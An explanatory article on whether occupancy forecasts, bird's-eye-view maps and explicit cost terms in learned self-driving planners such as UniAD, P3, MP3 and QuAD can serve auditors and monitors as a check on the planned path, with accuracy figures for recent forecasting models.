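# Occupancy forecasts and bird's-eye-view outputs as a check on driving planners

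## What a driving model produces between its sensors and its planned path

A self-driving system uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) to produce a planned path, which is a series of timed positions for the vehicle over the next few seconds. Many learned systems also produce intermediate outputs that a person can read, such as maps of the road from above, predicted paths for other road users, and forecasts of which patches of ground will be occupied at a given moment. Engineers added most of these to help the model learn to drive. An engineer looking for a fault, a crash investigator or an automatic onboard monitor could also use them to check the planner. Researchers have begun to test whether these outputs provide a better check than the model's written explanations or predicted camera images.

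### One street, from camera images to a path

In this example, the ego vehicle (the one the system drives) is travelling along a two-way street at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). A delivery van is parked 30 metres ahead, partly in the lane. A cyclist in front of the ego vehicle will soon have to swing out around the van, and a car is coming the other way.

UniAD is a useful example because it produces nearly every kind of output in common use. It is an end-to-end planner, a driving model trained as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path. *Goal-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives its dimensions in full.

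The camera images show the street in perspective and in pixels. UniAD first converts them into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a representation of the scene from above, in metres around the ego vehicle. Its BEV is a grid of 200 by 200 cells, each about half a metre across, which reaches 51.2 metres ahead, behind and to each side. The van covers an area about four cells wide and eleven long, and the cyclist is little more than one cell wide. Each cell holds 256 numbers, called features, which are the network's internal activations. A person can't identify a van from these numbers directly, but further parts of the network decode them into a readable form.

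Two parts of the model describe the present scene. One detects road users and gives each a class, a three-dimensional box in metres, and an identity that stays the same from frame to frame. The other maps lanes, dividers, pedestrian crossings and the drivable area on the BEV grid.

The next two outputs are forecasts. A motion prediction gives the paths that another road user may take. UniAD predicts six paths for each road user, each with a score and a point every half second for six seconds. One of the cyclist's paths might swing out around the van, while another stops behind it. An occupancy forecast is a series of grids in which each cell holds the probability that something occupies that place at a given time. UniAD produces five grids, one for the present and one for each of the next four half-second steps. The last output is the planned path, six positions over three seconds, which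 also depends on a navigation command to turn left, turn right or keep forward.

The occupancy forecast ends at two seconds and the planned path at three, so an overseer cannot check the last third of the path against the grid. Motion predictions reach that far, but only for road users the model has detected. The grid also covers a limited distance. If the ego vehicle and an oncoming car each travel at 10 metres per second, they close at 20 metres per second, and a car just beyond the edge of the grid can reach the ego vehicle in about 2.6 seconds, before the planned path ends.

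Each output has its own loss, the error that training tries to reduce. The box loss counts wrong classes and misplaced boxes, and the map loss also counts poor overlap between the drawn regions and the labelled ones. Labels for the future come from the recording, which shows where the cyclist went. The motion loss falls as the model gives that path more probability, and the occupancy loss compares the forecast with the labelled footprint cell by cell. The planning loss penalises differences between the planned path and the human driver's, and adds a collision penalty for overlapping other road users. Hu and colleagues compute the collision penalty three times, with the ego vehicle's outline at its true size, enlarged by half a metre, and enlarged by a metre. They train tracking and mapping first, then train on the sum of all the losses. In that sum, only the collision penalty ties the planned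 path to where other road users will be.

### Lists and grids

The boxes and the occupancy forecast describe the same street in different ways. The boxes form an object list, with one entry per road user. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, each entry holds an identifier, a probability that the object exists, its class, position, velocity, predicted paths and shape. An investigator can easily pick out a cyclist and follow that entry through time.

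An object is only added to the list, though, if it scores above a threshold. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* gives a threshold of 0.35 for its standard lidar detector and 0.2 for a camera-based one. UniAD uses 0.4 for a new object and 0.35 for one it is already tracking, and it removes a tracked object that stays below 0.35 for two seconds. Suppose the van, with its rear doors open and a ramp down, looks unlike the vans in the training data and scores 0.3. With a threshold of 0.35, the van is left off the list, and the list has no record that it scored just below the threshold.

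In *Perceive, Predict, and Plan*, Sadat, Casas and colleagues (2020) argue against lists because the vehicle can hit a solid object that scores just below the threshold. Their planner predicts occupancy directly, with no detection step first, in 0.4-metre cells at eleven moments from the present to five seconds ahead. It has separate layers for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, with further classes that distinguish parked vehicles from oncoming ones and others for road users hidden from view. The doubtful van remains in such a grid as a patch of low probability, with the outline that the sensor data suggest, including the ramp. If the cyclist might stop or swing out, both places get some probability.

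A cell with an occupancy probability of 0.4 does not show an investigator which road user it belongs to. Hu and colleagues add that dense grids take so much computation that they usually cover a shorter horizon than motion predictions. A grid can also omit the same road users as an object list. UniAD forecasts occupancy separately for each road user its tracker has kept and then merges the results, so a van missing from the tracker's list will also be missing from the grid.

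The term "occupancy" is also used for simpler data. ROS's *OccupancyGrid*, a standard message format in robotics, describes a single map with no future steps, whose cells are often just 0 for free, 1 for definitely occupied and −1 for unknown. An overseer who hears that a vehicle "logs occupancy" needs to ask whether the log contains forecasts and whether the cells hold real probabilities.

### Modular stacks and end-to-end planners

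How much an output reveals about the plan depends on where it sits in the system. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the older design, the modular stack, as a sequence of separate perception, prediction and planning parts that pass boxes and trajectories from one to the next. Autoware is one such stack, and its *Planning* page lists what its default, rule-based planner receives: the object list, a set of obstacle points with no shape or velocity, an occupancy grid that marks blind spots as unknown, traffic light states, a map, and the ego vehicle's own position and motion. The planner receives no camera images. If the van appears in none of those inputs, the planner cannot steer around it, and a complete log of the inputs contains everything about the street that could have affected the plan.

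The obstacle points are there partly because object lists can miss things. A van that the detector misses may still show up as a cluster of laser returns, and Autoware also groups such clusters into rough objects for its tracker. Some information is still lost because Autoware's *simpl prediction*, an optional learned motion predictor, handles at most 50 road users and publishes paths only for the classes on its list. Kapse (2026) notes more generally in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that a detector typically passes on a box and a class label and discards the rest of the scene, and that an early mistake affects every later part of the system.

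End-to-end planners loosen these interfaces but don't always remove them. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a system is end-to-end if it is trained jointly towards the final plan, and that many such systems still produce boxes, maps and occupancy internally. They distinguish outputs that only help the network form useful features during training, which engineers remove before the vehicle drives, from outputs that remain available while it drives. A monitor can use only the second kind, and the survey's authors ask researchers to report which outputs belong to each.

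Even a visible output may be a side product. UniAD's planner draws on the BEV features directly, so information about the van can reach the path without passing through the object list. Hu and colleagues show a case in which the tracker missed a stationary car in two successive frames while the planner's attention map, which marks the areas the planner weights most, responded strongly to it. They present this as robustness, and for the passengers it may well be. For someone auditing the object list it is bad news, since the list left out a car that the planner was apparently taking into account. (Attention maps are only suggestive on this point. They show where a network draws information from, and the path may or may not change as a result.)

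The distinction between the designs is also becoming less clear. Autoware now offers an optional learned planner that takes the tracked objects as input and leaves the rest of the system's outputs unchanged.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Most evidence about planners comes from one of two kinds of test. In an open-loop test, the model receives a recorded drive, and researchers compare its planned path with the path the human driver took, usually by measuring the average distance between them in metres. The plan has no effect on the rest of the recording. In a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the vehicle follows the plan, so the plan affects the images the model receives next.

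If each new plan drifts 30 centimetres towards a parked van, an open-loop test records a small error each time, then puts the vehicle back on the human driver's path for the next frame. In a closed-loop test, the drifts add up until the vehicle scrapes the van.

Some tests combine features of open-loop and closed-loop testing. *DriveE2E* (2025), a simulated benchmark, sorts tests by what controls the other road users and where the ego vehicle's observations come from. Both come from a recording in open-loop testing and from software in typical closed-loop testing. DriveE2E simulates the observations but replays the other road users from recordings, so an oncoming car will not brake if the ego vehicle strays into its lane.

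A planner can score well in open-loop tests without seeing the road. UniAD and many of its successors report results on nuScenes, a dataset of real drives. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) found that 73.9% of nuScenes is straight driving. In the same study, a small network with no cameras, given only the vehicle's own motion and the driving command, planned paths that were on average 0.35 metres from the human path, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a full end-to-end planner with cameras.

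Earlier work found no reliable relation between a plan's distance from the human path and closed-loop driving. Better open-loop scores are somewhat more predictive. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results on NAVSIM, which scores plans on real recordings for safety and progress, with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.90 across the eight planners with complete data, but that is a small sample, and some planners ranked differently on the two benchmarks. NAVSIM's collision score alone had a correlation of only 0.45.

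According to *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), compressing BEV features before they reached the planner made closed-loop driving more robust. Finer features had improved perception in open-loop tests, and researchers had expected them to improve planning too. If designers compress the features this way, a sharp BEV display may contain detail that the planner never receives.

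### Other traces, and three questions to ask of any of them

A driving model can produce more than boxes and grids. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes images and text and produces a planned path, often with a written explanation or a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before or alongside the answer. Other models predict the images their cameras will soon record, and may use those images as a visual chain of thought. Still others use latent reasoning, which is intermediate computation that stays in internal vectors and has no readable form.

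An overseer can ask whether each of these traces is true, whether changing it would change the plan, and whether the plan is consistent with it. Any one of the answers can be no while the other two are yes. Guan and colleagues warn that a correct intermediate output does not guarantee a safe action.

When a modular stack reads a red light as green, the only failure is that the reading is false. The planner uses the reading and produces a path that agrees with it, so the vehicle drives into crossing traffic. Kapse uses a misread traffic light as the standard example of a small error that grows as it passes through the stack.

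Li and colleagues tested how much the paths planned by one model, VAD, depend on the objects it detects. With normal images, VAD detected objects tolerably well, scoring 45.5 out of 100, and its paths were close to the human driver's. A person watching the display would have seen a plausible scene and a plan that matched it. When the researchers replaced the images with blank ones, the detection score fell to zero, but the average path error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. When they kept the normal images and halved the speed reading, the error rose to 3.19 metres while detection was unchanged. The plan therefore depended far more on the speed reading than on the detected objects. The cameras still had some effect, since blank images raised the collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54%, and that effect might have been larger on a dataset with more turns.

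Agreement can fail even when the forecast is right and the planner uses it. Suppose the forecast correctly places the cyclist a metre and a half out from the van in two seconds' time. The planner slows the car in response, but too little, and the path still crosses the cells where the cyclist will be. Hu and colleagues measured something close to this in UniAD, although its network first proposes a path without using the occupancy forecast, so dependence is also missing at that stage. A final step then moves the path away from cells that the forecast marks as occupied, while keeping it close to the original. With that step, collisions with recorded road users fell from 0.30% to 0.13% at one second and from 0.51% to 0.42% at two. In at least some of the avoided collisions, the forecast was right and the first path conflicted with it.

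Li and colleagues found that the correction raised the rate at which UniAD's paths hit the road's edge from 1.72% to 7.83%, an effect the correction's designers did not measure. The rate rose because the correction accounts for obstacles but not the road boundary. A check on whether the planned path agrees with the model's other outputs therefore has to cover the map as well as the occupancy grid.

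## Planners that choose a path by its cost on forecast occupancy

UniAD proposes a path first and then adjusts it to avoid cells that its forecast marks as occupied. Other planners use the forecast earlier, when they select the path. They generate a large set of candidate paths, calculate a cost for each, and drive the one with the lowest cost. If one term in that cost comes from the occupancy forecast, the forecast is part of the choice by design, and an engineer can find where it enters the calculation. Raquel Urtasun's group, at the University of Toronto, Uber and later the self-driving company Waabi, developed the main line of these planners and made most of the comparisons between them.

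### A learned cost, with the detections to one side

*End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes the group's first design, originally presented in 2019. A shared network turns ten lidar sweeps and a detailed map into features, which feed two separate branches. One branch outputs boxes around other vehicles and forecasts their positions over the next three seconds. The other outputs a cost volume, a stack of BEV grids with one for each future moment. Each cell holds a number for how bad it would be for the ego vehicle to be there at that time. The second branch computes these costs from the shared features, not from the first branch's forecasts.

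The planner samples paths that a car can physically steer, looks up the cost at each position along each path, and adds the results:

path cost = Σₜ cₜ(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the ego vehicle's position at step t, and cₜ is the cost grid for that step. Training adjusts the cost volume until the human driver's path costs less than other sampled paths, so the costs don't need to be labeled by hand. The required gap is larger for paths far from the human one, and larger still for paths that break traffic rules or hit something.

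On the street with the delivery van, an investigator would see predicted positions for an oncoming car and, probably, a patch of high cost in the same places. The two tend to coincide because both branches use the same features, but neither is computed from the other. If the detection branch missed the car, the cost volume would not change. Sadat and colleagues objected that separate branches can give inconsistent estimates, so the planner might ignore a vehicle that the model has detected. Biswas, Casas and colleagues (2024) concluded in *QuAD* that outputs the planner does not use cannot explain its decisions.

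An experiment by Zeng and colleagues supports the objection. They trained two versions of their planner without the extra penalty for collisions and rule-breaking. The version that also learned to detect vehicles had a collision rate of 1.40% within three seconds, compared with 1.42% without detection training. Detection training did reduce traffic violations, from 3.85% to 3.26%. Adding the penalty reduced collisions more, to 0.78%.

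They also tested a planner that an auditor could easily have followed. It scored the same sampled paths with a hand-written cost of 0 for road the vehicle could take, 255 inside a detected object's box, and 100 elsewhere. Its collision rate was 2.21%, nearly three times that of the planner with the learned cost volume.

### P3: the forecast becomes the cost

Sadat and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of learning while making the plan follow from the forecast. Their planner, P3, combines several speed profiles (stop, accelerate to a given speed, hold the current speed) with several sideways movements (stay in the lane, edge around an obstacle, change lanes). For each resulting path, it lays the ego vehicle's outline on the occupancy grid at every time step and takes the highest probability among the cells that the outline touches. The occupancy cost is then

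occupancy cost = Σ (a · O + b · O⁺ · v)

with the sum running over all time steps and all classes of road user. O is the highest probability under the outline, O⁺ is the highest probability under an outline enlarged by a safety margin, and v is the ego vehicle's speed. The weights a and b are learned. The first term penalises driving through space that may be occupied, and the second penalises driving fast near it. Passing the van at 10 metres per second adds twice as much through the second term as passing it at 5.

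P3 adds costs for leaving the lane or road, running a red light, speeding, uncomfortable movements and slow progress. It trains the weights much as the earlier planner trained its cost volume, by giving the human driver's path a lower cost than the alternatives. Because the classes have separate weights, training can make the planner keep farther from oncoming cars than from parked ones.

In open-loop tests, 1.78% of P3's paths hit another road user within five seconds, compared with 5.22% for the Neural Motion Planner. Sadat and colleagues suggest that the consistent use of forecasts explains the gap, but they also name other differences, such as P3 checking the vehicle's whole outline when the older planner checked only its centre point. They made a fairer comparison with a version of P3 that used predicted trajectories instead of grids. Both versions drove in 80 simulated scenes in which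 vehicles emerged from hidden positions and did not give way. The grid version collided in 9.8% of runs, compared with 18.5% for the trajectory version, but it also drove about 5% slower.

### Recomputing one choice

An invented example with a single occupancy weight shows how an auditor can use such a cost. The ego vehicle is behind the cyclist. On path A it slows and waits, and on path B it pulls out at once.

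| | Path A: wait | Path B: pull out |
|---|---|---|
| Highest occupancy under the outline at four time steps | 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07 | 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 |
| Summed occupancy | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Progress cost | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Total cost with occupancy weight 10 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Total cost with occupancy weight 5 | 2.85 | 2.4 |

With the same forecast, the vehicle waits at a weight of 10 and pulls out at a weight of 5, and the two paths have equal cost at a weight of 8. An auditor who has the grid, the candidate paths and the weights can repeat the calculation and confirm the choice. An auditor who has only the grid can see that path B runs through more probable occupancy but cannot tell which path the planner would select.

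Any change in the forecast occupancy under a path changes that path's cost by design, but the plan changes only when a different path becomes the cheapest. In the example, with a weight of 10, path A stays cheapest until its summed occupancy rises from 0.17 to more than 0.20, so a forecast error of 0.04 would be enough to send the vehicle around the cyclist. If the progress costs were further apart, even a much larger error would not change the plan.

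The sum is also a score rather than the probability of a crash. Suppose the forecast includes an object with a probability of 0.05, and the object stays under the ego vehicle's outline for eight time steps. It adds 0.4 to the sum, although the chance that it exists is still 0.05. Another path that meets a probability of 0.3 at a single step adds only 0.3, though most people would call it riskier.

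### MP3: occupancy that an auditor can trace

P3's grid for two seconds ahead might show a patch of probability beside the van but not where it came from. The grid also contains no velocities, which a planner needs to keep a safe following distance. *MP3* (Casas, Sadat and Urtasun, 2021) addressed both problems by predicting occupancy only for the present, along with a motion field that moves it forward in time.

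For each occupied cell and each half-second step, the motion field gives up to three possible velocities and their probabilities. The probability that occupancy moves from cell i to cell j in one step is

flow(i→j) = Σₖ P(i is occupied) · P(motion k) · P(motion k ends in j)

Several cells may send occupancy to the same place. The model therefore calculates the probability that none of them does, and subtracts it from one:

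P(j is occupied at the next step) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − flow(i→j))

Suppose the cyclist's cell has an occupancy of 0.8, and the cyclist has a 0.7 chance of swinging out and a 0.3 chance of stopping. A flow of 0.56 goes to the cell beside the van, and 0.24 stays behind it. If a second cyclist's cell adds a flow of 0.1 to the cell beside the van, the occupancy of that cell becomes 1 − (0.44 × 0.9), or about 0.60. An auditor can work backwards through this calculation to find that most of the 0.60 came from the first cyclist.

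MP3's collision cost finds the highest occupancy probability under the ego vehicle's outline for each class of road user and adds these together. A separate following-distance cost covers cells up to 20 metres ahead. It measures how far the gap would fall short if whatever is in those cells braked hard while the ego vehicle braked comfortably. MP3 also predicts its own map and penalises any path on which the vehicle's outline touches cells that are probably not road. It gets traffic-light colours from a separate system, so an auditor would also need that system's log.

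In 164 closed-loop simulations, MP3 completed 74% without colliding or leaving the road or route, while the Neural Motion Planner completed 23%. Much of that gap comes from route-following, because the Neural Motion Planner received no instructions about where to turn. Distance travelled per collision is a better guide to the value of the occupancy cost. MP3 travelled 1,037 metres per collision, and the Neural Motion Planner travelled 332. The quality of the forecast also mattered. When Casas and colleagues trained MP3's motion field only on velocities, and not also on the future occupancy it produced, the distance per collision fell to 546 metres. They point out that small velocity errors accumulate from step to step.

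### QuAD: forecasts only where the vehicle might go

P3 and MP3 forecast occupancy for the whole area around the vehicle, most of which the vehicle cannot reach in five seconds. QuAD, the planner that Biswas and colleagues built, reverses the order. It generates the candidate paths first, then queries a network for the probability that particular points will be occupied at particular times. The points lie under and around the ego vehicle's outline along each path. Its collision cost is

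collision cost = w · Σₜ (T − t) · max ψ(q)

where ψ(q) is the forecast probability at point q, the maximum covers all points under the outline at step t, and T is the number of steps. At 30 metres per second the vehicle covers 15 metres in half a second, so QuAD stretches the outline to include the ground between one step and the next.

The factor T − t gives earlier overlaps more weight. With ten steps, a probability of 0.1 at the first step contributes 1.0 to the sum, and a probability of 0.9 at the last step contributes 0.9. This weighting is reasonable because the vehicle will replan many times before the last step. But an investigator who looked only at the forecast would probably misjudge which overlap the planner penalized more.

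QuAD's way of saving computation also limits what a log can contain. Many candidate paths run close together, so QuAD rounds their points to a half-metre grid and queries each location once. Planning time fell from about 700 to 250 milliseconds, while the collision rate rose from about 1% to 2%. A log of these queries covers only places near a candidate path. Biswas and colleagues had to query the model again across a regular grid to draw the full occupancy maps in their paper. An investigator who wanted the model's forecast for other places would need the model and the scene features from that moment.

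In simulated highway scenarios designed to be dangerous, QuAD collided in 2.1% of runs, P3 in 6.8% and the Neural Motion Planner in 14.2%. The same type of planner collided in 30.5% of runs when connected to a different occupancy forecaster, OccFlow, so its safety depends on the quality of the forecast.

In one of their scenarios, a car cuts in front of the ego vehicle. The forecasts in P3 and OccFlow did not allow for that possibility, and both planners crashed into the car. An investigator could see from those forecasts that the cut-in was missing. The Neural Motion Planner, which has a separate cost volume, is harder to audit, but it avoided the car.

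### Newer planners: a cost, an input, or both

More recent designs often rely less exclusively on the forecast. *Occupancy Prediction-Guided Neural Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Huang and Lv, 2023) still uses the forecast in an explicit optimisation, but only to refine a plan that a network has already produced.

*Driving in the Occupancy World* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) presents Drive-OccWorld, which runs on cameras alone. Its planner starts with an explicit cost. One term penalises paths that overlap with or come too close to other road users, another penalises paths that leave the road, and a third comes from a learned cost map of the kind the Neural Motion Planner used. The planner selects the lowest-cost candidate for the next step, then forecasts the following step assuming the vehicle takes that path.

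In Drive-OccWorld, another network then refines the selected path using the BEV features directly and outputs the final plan. An auditor who recomputes the costs therefore gets the path before refinement, which may differ from the path the vehicle drives.

Yang and colleagues measured what each part contributes in open-loop tests of up to 1.5 seconds. The full system had an average collision rate of 0.09%. Without the cost for other road users the rate was 0.16%, without the learned cost map 0.14%, and without the road cost 0.11%. Removing the refinement had the largest effect and raised the rate to 0.20%. The readable costs matter in this system, but so do two parts that an auditor cannot read. (The largest of these differences is 0.11 percentage points, on a dataset where open-loop scores are a poor guide to driving.)

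*OccDriver* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the forecast as an input to a learned planner. Its network has two branches. The first proposes several rough paths. For each one, the second forecasts how the surrounding occupancy would develop if the ego vehicle took that path, and the first branch uses the forecast to refine it. In closed-loop tests on nuPlan, a benchmark based on real drives, OccDriver performed better than earlier planners, both when other road users reacted to the ego vehicle and when they didn't.

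Each of OccDriver's forecasts is specific to one candidate path, so an investigator who opened the wrong one would misread the plan. The grid for pulling out around the van might show the oncoming car slowing down to make room, while the grid for waiting shows it driving on. OccDriver's training also includes losses that reward consistency between paths and forecast occupancy, which should make the two agree more often but also makes their agreement weaker evidence that either is right.

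*OWMDrive* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) moves further from an explicit cost. It uses a diffusion planner, which starts from a noisy path and removes the noise in several steps. At each step, the network uses compressed features that represent the forecast for the next three seconds. A decoder can turn such features into a readable occupancy grid, but the planner has no occupancy weight to look up and no list of costs to add. To find out how much the forecast mattered, an overseer has to run the model again with a different forecast.

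Cheng and colleagues ran a limited test of how much the forecast helps by training versions of their planner with shorter forecasts or none. On nuScenes, their table shows the average distance from the human path falling from 0.59 metres with no forecast to 0.18 with a three-second forecast. Their text gives 0.57 and 0.25 for the same comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain. On NAVSIM the gain was small, from 87.6 to 88.4 out of 100, and reinforcement learning then raised the score to 90.8. They acknowledge that errors in the forecast may carry over into the path, and that the planner may be harder to interpret because it uses the forecast implicitly.

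*OccWAM* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) generates the forecast and the plan together rather than one after the other. The parts of the network responsible for each exchange information at every layer, so the path and the forecast influence each other. Halfway through, the model shifts its forecast to the ego vehicle's expected future positions, which leaves some cells with no prediction. It labels these cells as free space and records their locations in a separate mask. Anyone who inspected this intermediate grid without the mask would mistake unknown areas for free space.

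*Vision-Centric 4D Occupancy Forecasting and Planning* (2025) compared several ways of connecting forecasts to planners and found that a model's implicit future state, its internal features for the coming seconds, substantially improved planning accuracy. This gives designers a reason to build planners that use those features. But the features can contain information that the grid leaves out, so an auditor who sees only the grid may miss part of what the planner used.

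### How interpretable the explicit costs are

Planners with an explicit cost remain the easiest to audit, and their designers call them interpretable. That claim depends partly on what the grid values represent after training. In P3, the planning loss also trains the forecasting network. If human drivers leave a wide gap beside parked cars, the network can give their paths a lower cost than the alternatives by raising the forecast occupancy in the gap. The occupancy loss penalizes this because the labels mark the gap as empty, so the trained forecast may be a compromise between matching the labels and favoring the human paths.

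The size of this effect in P3 is hard to judge. Sadat and colleagues gave the planning loss a thousandth of the weight of the occupancy loss, but the two are in different units, so the ratio is not very informative. Joint training lowered the five-second collision rate from 1.96% to 1.78%. Either a more accurate grid or one better suited to the planner could explain the drop.

MP3 and QuAD both learn to forecast first, then freeze the forecasting network and fit only the cost weights. Casas and colleagues did this because it made training more stable. Biswas and colleagues also give interpretability as a reason, since fitting the planner can't change the forecasts once the network is frozen. This two-stage training answers the objection about the grid, and it may not reduce safety much, given how little P3 gained from joint training.

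Even with frozen forecasts, the weights may not match a human sense of risk. P3's training rule multiplies each weight by a positive number, so a weight that starts above zero stays above zero, and the planner never gets a reward for driving through occupied space. But the size of each weight depends on the data. If the recordings contain few moments when a shortcut close to a cyclist would have looked attractive, training may do little to raise the planner's cost for such shortcuts.

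Biswas and colleagues removed QuAD's costs one at a time and found that most had the effect their names suggest. Without the collision cost, the collision rate rose by 5.3 percentage points. Without the comfort cost, the ride became much jerkier, and without the progress cost, the vehicle covered 114 metres less. However, removing the cost for driving close to other vehicles lowered the collision rate by 0.6 points, a difference of only one or two crashes in about 200 scenarios.

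They also refitted the weights on different scenarios while leaving the forecasting network unchanged. QuAD collided in 1.6% of the safety tests with weights fitted to dangerous situations, 8.9% with weights fitted to an equal mix of dangerous and ordinary driving, and 36.3% with weights fitted only to ordinary driving. The last version gave the smoothest ride. An overseer comparing the three versions' forecasts for the same scene would have found no difference. The weights are few and stay fixed while the vehicle drives, so a manufacturer could store them with each software release. An investigator would need that copy to reconstruct any choice the planner made.

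## How accurate the forecasts are

An engineer can check an occupancy forecast against a recording of what happened seconds later. If the grid places the cyclist beside the van in two seconds' time, the recording from that moment shows whether the cyclist was there. An investigator can check one forecast made before a crash, and researchers check thousands from recorded drives.

Most of the recent results come from Occ3D-nuScenes, which adds occupancy labels to the nuScenes recordings. The labels cover an area of 80 by 80 metres around the ego vehicle, 6.4 metres high, in cells 0.4 metres across. Each cell's label is either "free" or one of 17 classes, such as car, pedestrian or drivable surface.

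### Scoring a grid

The standard score is intersection over union (IoU), which *DLWM* (2026) defines as

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

TP (true positives) is the number of cells that both the forecast and the labels mark as occupied. FP (false positives) is the number that only the forecast marks, and FN (false negatives) is the number that only the labels mark. A perfect forecast scores 1, which most papers report as 100%.

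On a bird's-eye-view grid of 0.4-metre cells, a car 4.8 metres long and 2 metres wide fills 12 by 5 cells, or 60. If the forecast has the right shape but is 0.8 metres too far to the left, 36 cells overlap, 24 are false positives and 24 are false negatives, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 36/84, or 0.43. A pedestrian fills about two cells by two, and the same error gives an IoU of 0. A low score for pedestrians can therefore mean either that the model missed people entirely or that it placed them less than a metre from their true position.

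Plain IoU treats all occupied cells alike, including road surface. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages the scores for each class, so pedestrians count as much as road.

Both scores can be inflated. *OPUS* (2024) notes that a model can raise its mIoU by marking too many cells as occupied. For example, it can make every surface too thick, because scoring often skips the cells hidden behind a surface and so doesn't penalize extra cells there. *Fully Sparse 3D Occupancy Prediction* (2023) proposed a ray-based score, RayIoU, partly for this reason. RayIoU sends simulated lidar rays through the predicted and labelled grids and compares the first surface each ray hits. A ray is a true positive if the classes match and the distances to the two surfaces differ by less than a threshold.

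Suppose ten rays hit the van in the ground truth. In the predicted grid, six hit it with an error of 0.6 metres, two hit it with an error of 1.5 metres, and two pass through to a building behind. With a threshold of 1 metre, there are six true positives, two false positives and four false negatives, so the van's score is 6/12, or 0.5. With a threshold of 2 or 4 metres, the score is 8/10, or 0.8. RayIoU is the average of the scores at the three thresholds, which is 0.7.

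### From the present to eight seconds ahead

Models make many errors even when estimating current occupancy. *OccStress* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares ten such models on nuScenes. The best camera-only model had an mIoU of 44.0, and the best model with cameras and lidar had 51.6. The supplementary materials for *DrivePI* (2026) compare models by RayIoU on Occ3D-nuScenes. DrivePI, a driving model built on a language model, scored highest with 46.0, and OPUS, the previous best, scored 41.2. DrivePI's score rises only from 42.2 to 49.2 as the allowed distance error increases from 1 metre to 4, so most of its remaining errors are wrong classes or surfaces more than 4 metres out of place.

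*Write, Evolve, Read* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results for forecasts from cameras, using a model called PersistWorld. The model keeps a three-dimensional record of what the cameras have captured and adds to it with each new set of images. The table compares PersistWorld with SparseWorld-TC, the strongest earlier camera model.

| | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 5 s | 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
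| PersistWorld, IoU | 68.4 | 67.9 | 67.2 | 64.9 | 58.8 |
| SparseWorld-TC, IoU | 50.2 | 48.8 | 47.0 | 42.7 | 34.4 |
| PersistWorld, mIoU | 30.9 | 28.6 | 26.7 | 22.9 | 16.9 |
| SparseWorld-TC, mIoU | 27.8 | 25.3 | 23.1 | 18.5 | 11.9 |

PersistWorld's IoU falls very little over three seconds, mainly because streets barely change in that time. Wang and colleagues sorted the occupied cells of each future scene into three groups. One second ahead, 81% were unchanged places that the sensors had already recorded, such as road and buildings. Places that had changed never made up more than 5%. The rest had not appeared in any earlier frame, and their share grew from 14% at one second to 62% at eight.

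The changed places matter most to a planner because they include the cells that moving road users enter. Over the first three seconds, PersistWorld and SparseWorld-TC both had an IoU of 45.3 there, so PersistWorld's large lead in the table comes from retaining the unchanged parts of the street better. Both models still did much better in the changed places than a copy of the last true scene, which scored 26.3.

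Zheng and colleagues gave the same forecasters different inputs and found that errors in the starting occupancy also lower scores. I²-World, one of the forecasters, had an average mIoU of 39.8 over three seconds when it started from the true occupancy. The score fell to 21.4 when it started from occupancy estimated with cameras and lidar, and to 17.3 with cameras alone. Heavy simulated snow reduced the best camera-only model's score for estimating present occupancy from 44.0 to 5.7. Forecasters trained on nuScenes also transferred poorly to recordings from Waymo, a self-driving company, scoring between 2.5 and 6.5 with camera-based input.

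Scores from different papers can be hard to compare. For I²-World with the same camera-based input, Wang and colleagues list an average IoU of 40.6, while *Geometry-Aware Spatio-Temporal Context Modeling for 4D Occupancy Forecasting* (2026) lists 28.8. The two scores probably cover different sets of cells.

The results in the table also depend on the researchers having given the model the ego vehicle's true future path. When the path came from a planner instead, PersistWorld's average mIoU over three seconds fell from 28.7 to 22.4. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, which compares the forecast with the view from where the vehicle actually went, so a correct forecast drawn from a slightly wrong position loses points. An investigator could avoid this penalty by placing the forecast and the recording on the same fixed map.

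### Cars, pedestrians and unusual objects

Averaged over the first three seconds, PersistWorld's IoU was 79.5 for drivable surface, 25.6 for cars, 21.1 for trucks and 20.3 for buses. It was 13.2 for bicycles, 12.8 for traffic cones and 9.9 for pedestrians. The pedestrian score was more than double SparseWorld-TC's 4.0, but still very low for an output that someone might use to check whether a car will hit a person.

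Small size explains some of the low scores, as the example of the 0.8-metre error shows. It does not explain the 13.9 for construction vehicles, which are large but rare and oddly shaped. The catch-all class "others" scored 9.2. A delivery van with its ramp down probably falls between an ordinary truck and these two classes.

Wang and colleagues also show how individual forecasts fail. In one scene, a car about 15 metres ahead waited at a traffic light through every input frame. The light changed and the car drove off, but the forecast for three seconds ahead still marked 95% of the area where it had stood as occupied. Nothing in the input showed that the car was about to move. In another scene, the forecast showed pedestrians walking along a pavement as streaks covering the places they might reach. An overseer can read a streak as uncertainty, but the forecast showed the waiting car as solidly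 as it would a parked one.

### What the labels leave out

The camera scores above cover only the cells inside a "camera mask", meaning the cells the cameras could see at the future moment being forecast. A child hidden behind the van at that moment is outside the mask, so the model loses no points for missing the child, or for predicting a child there when there is none. The choice of mask also affects which models can be compared. *Easy3D-Labels* (2025) uses only RayIoU on a second set of nuScenes labels, because those labels have no camera mask and mIoU would be unfair to models trained without human labels.

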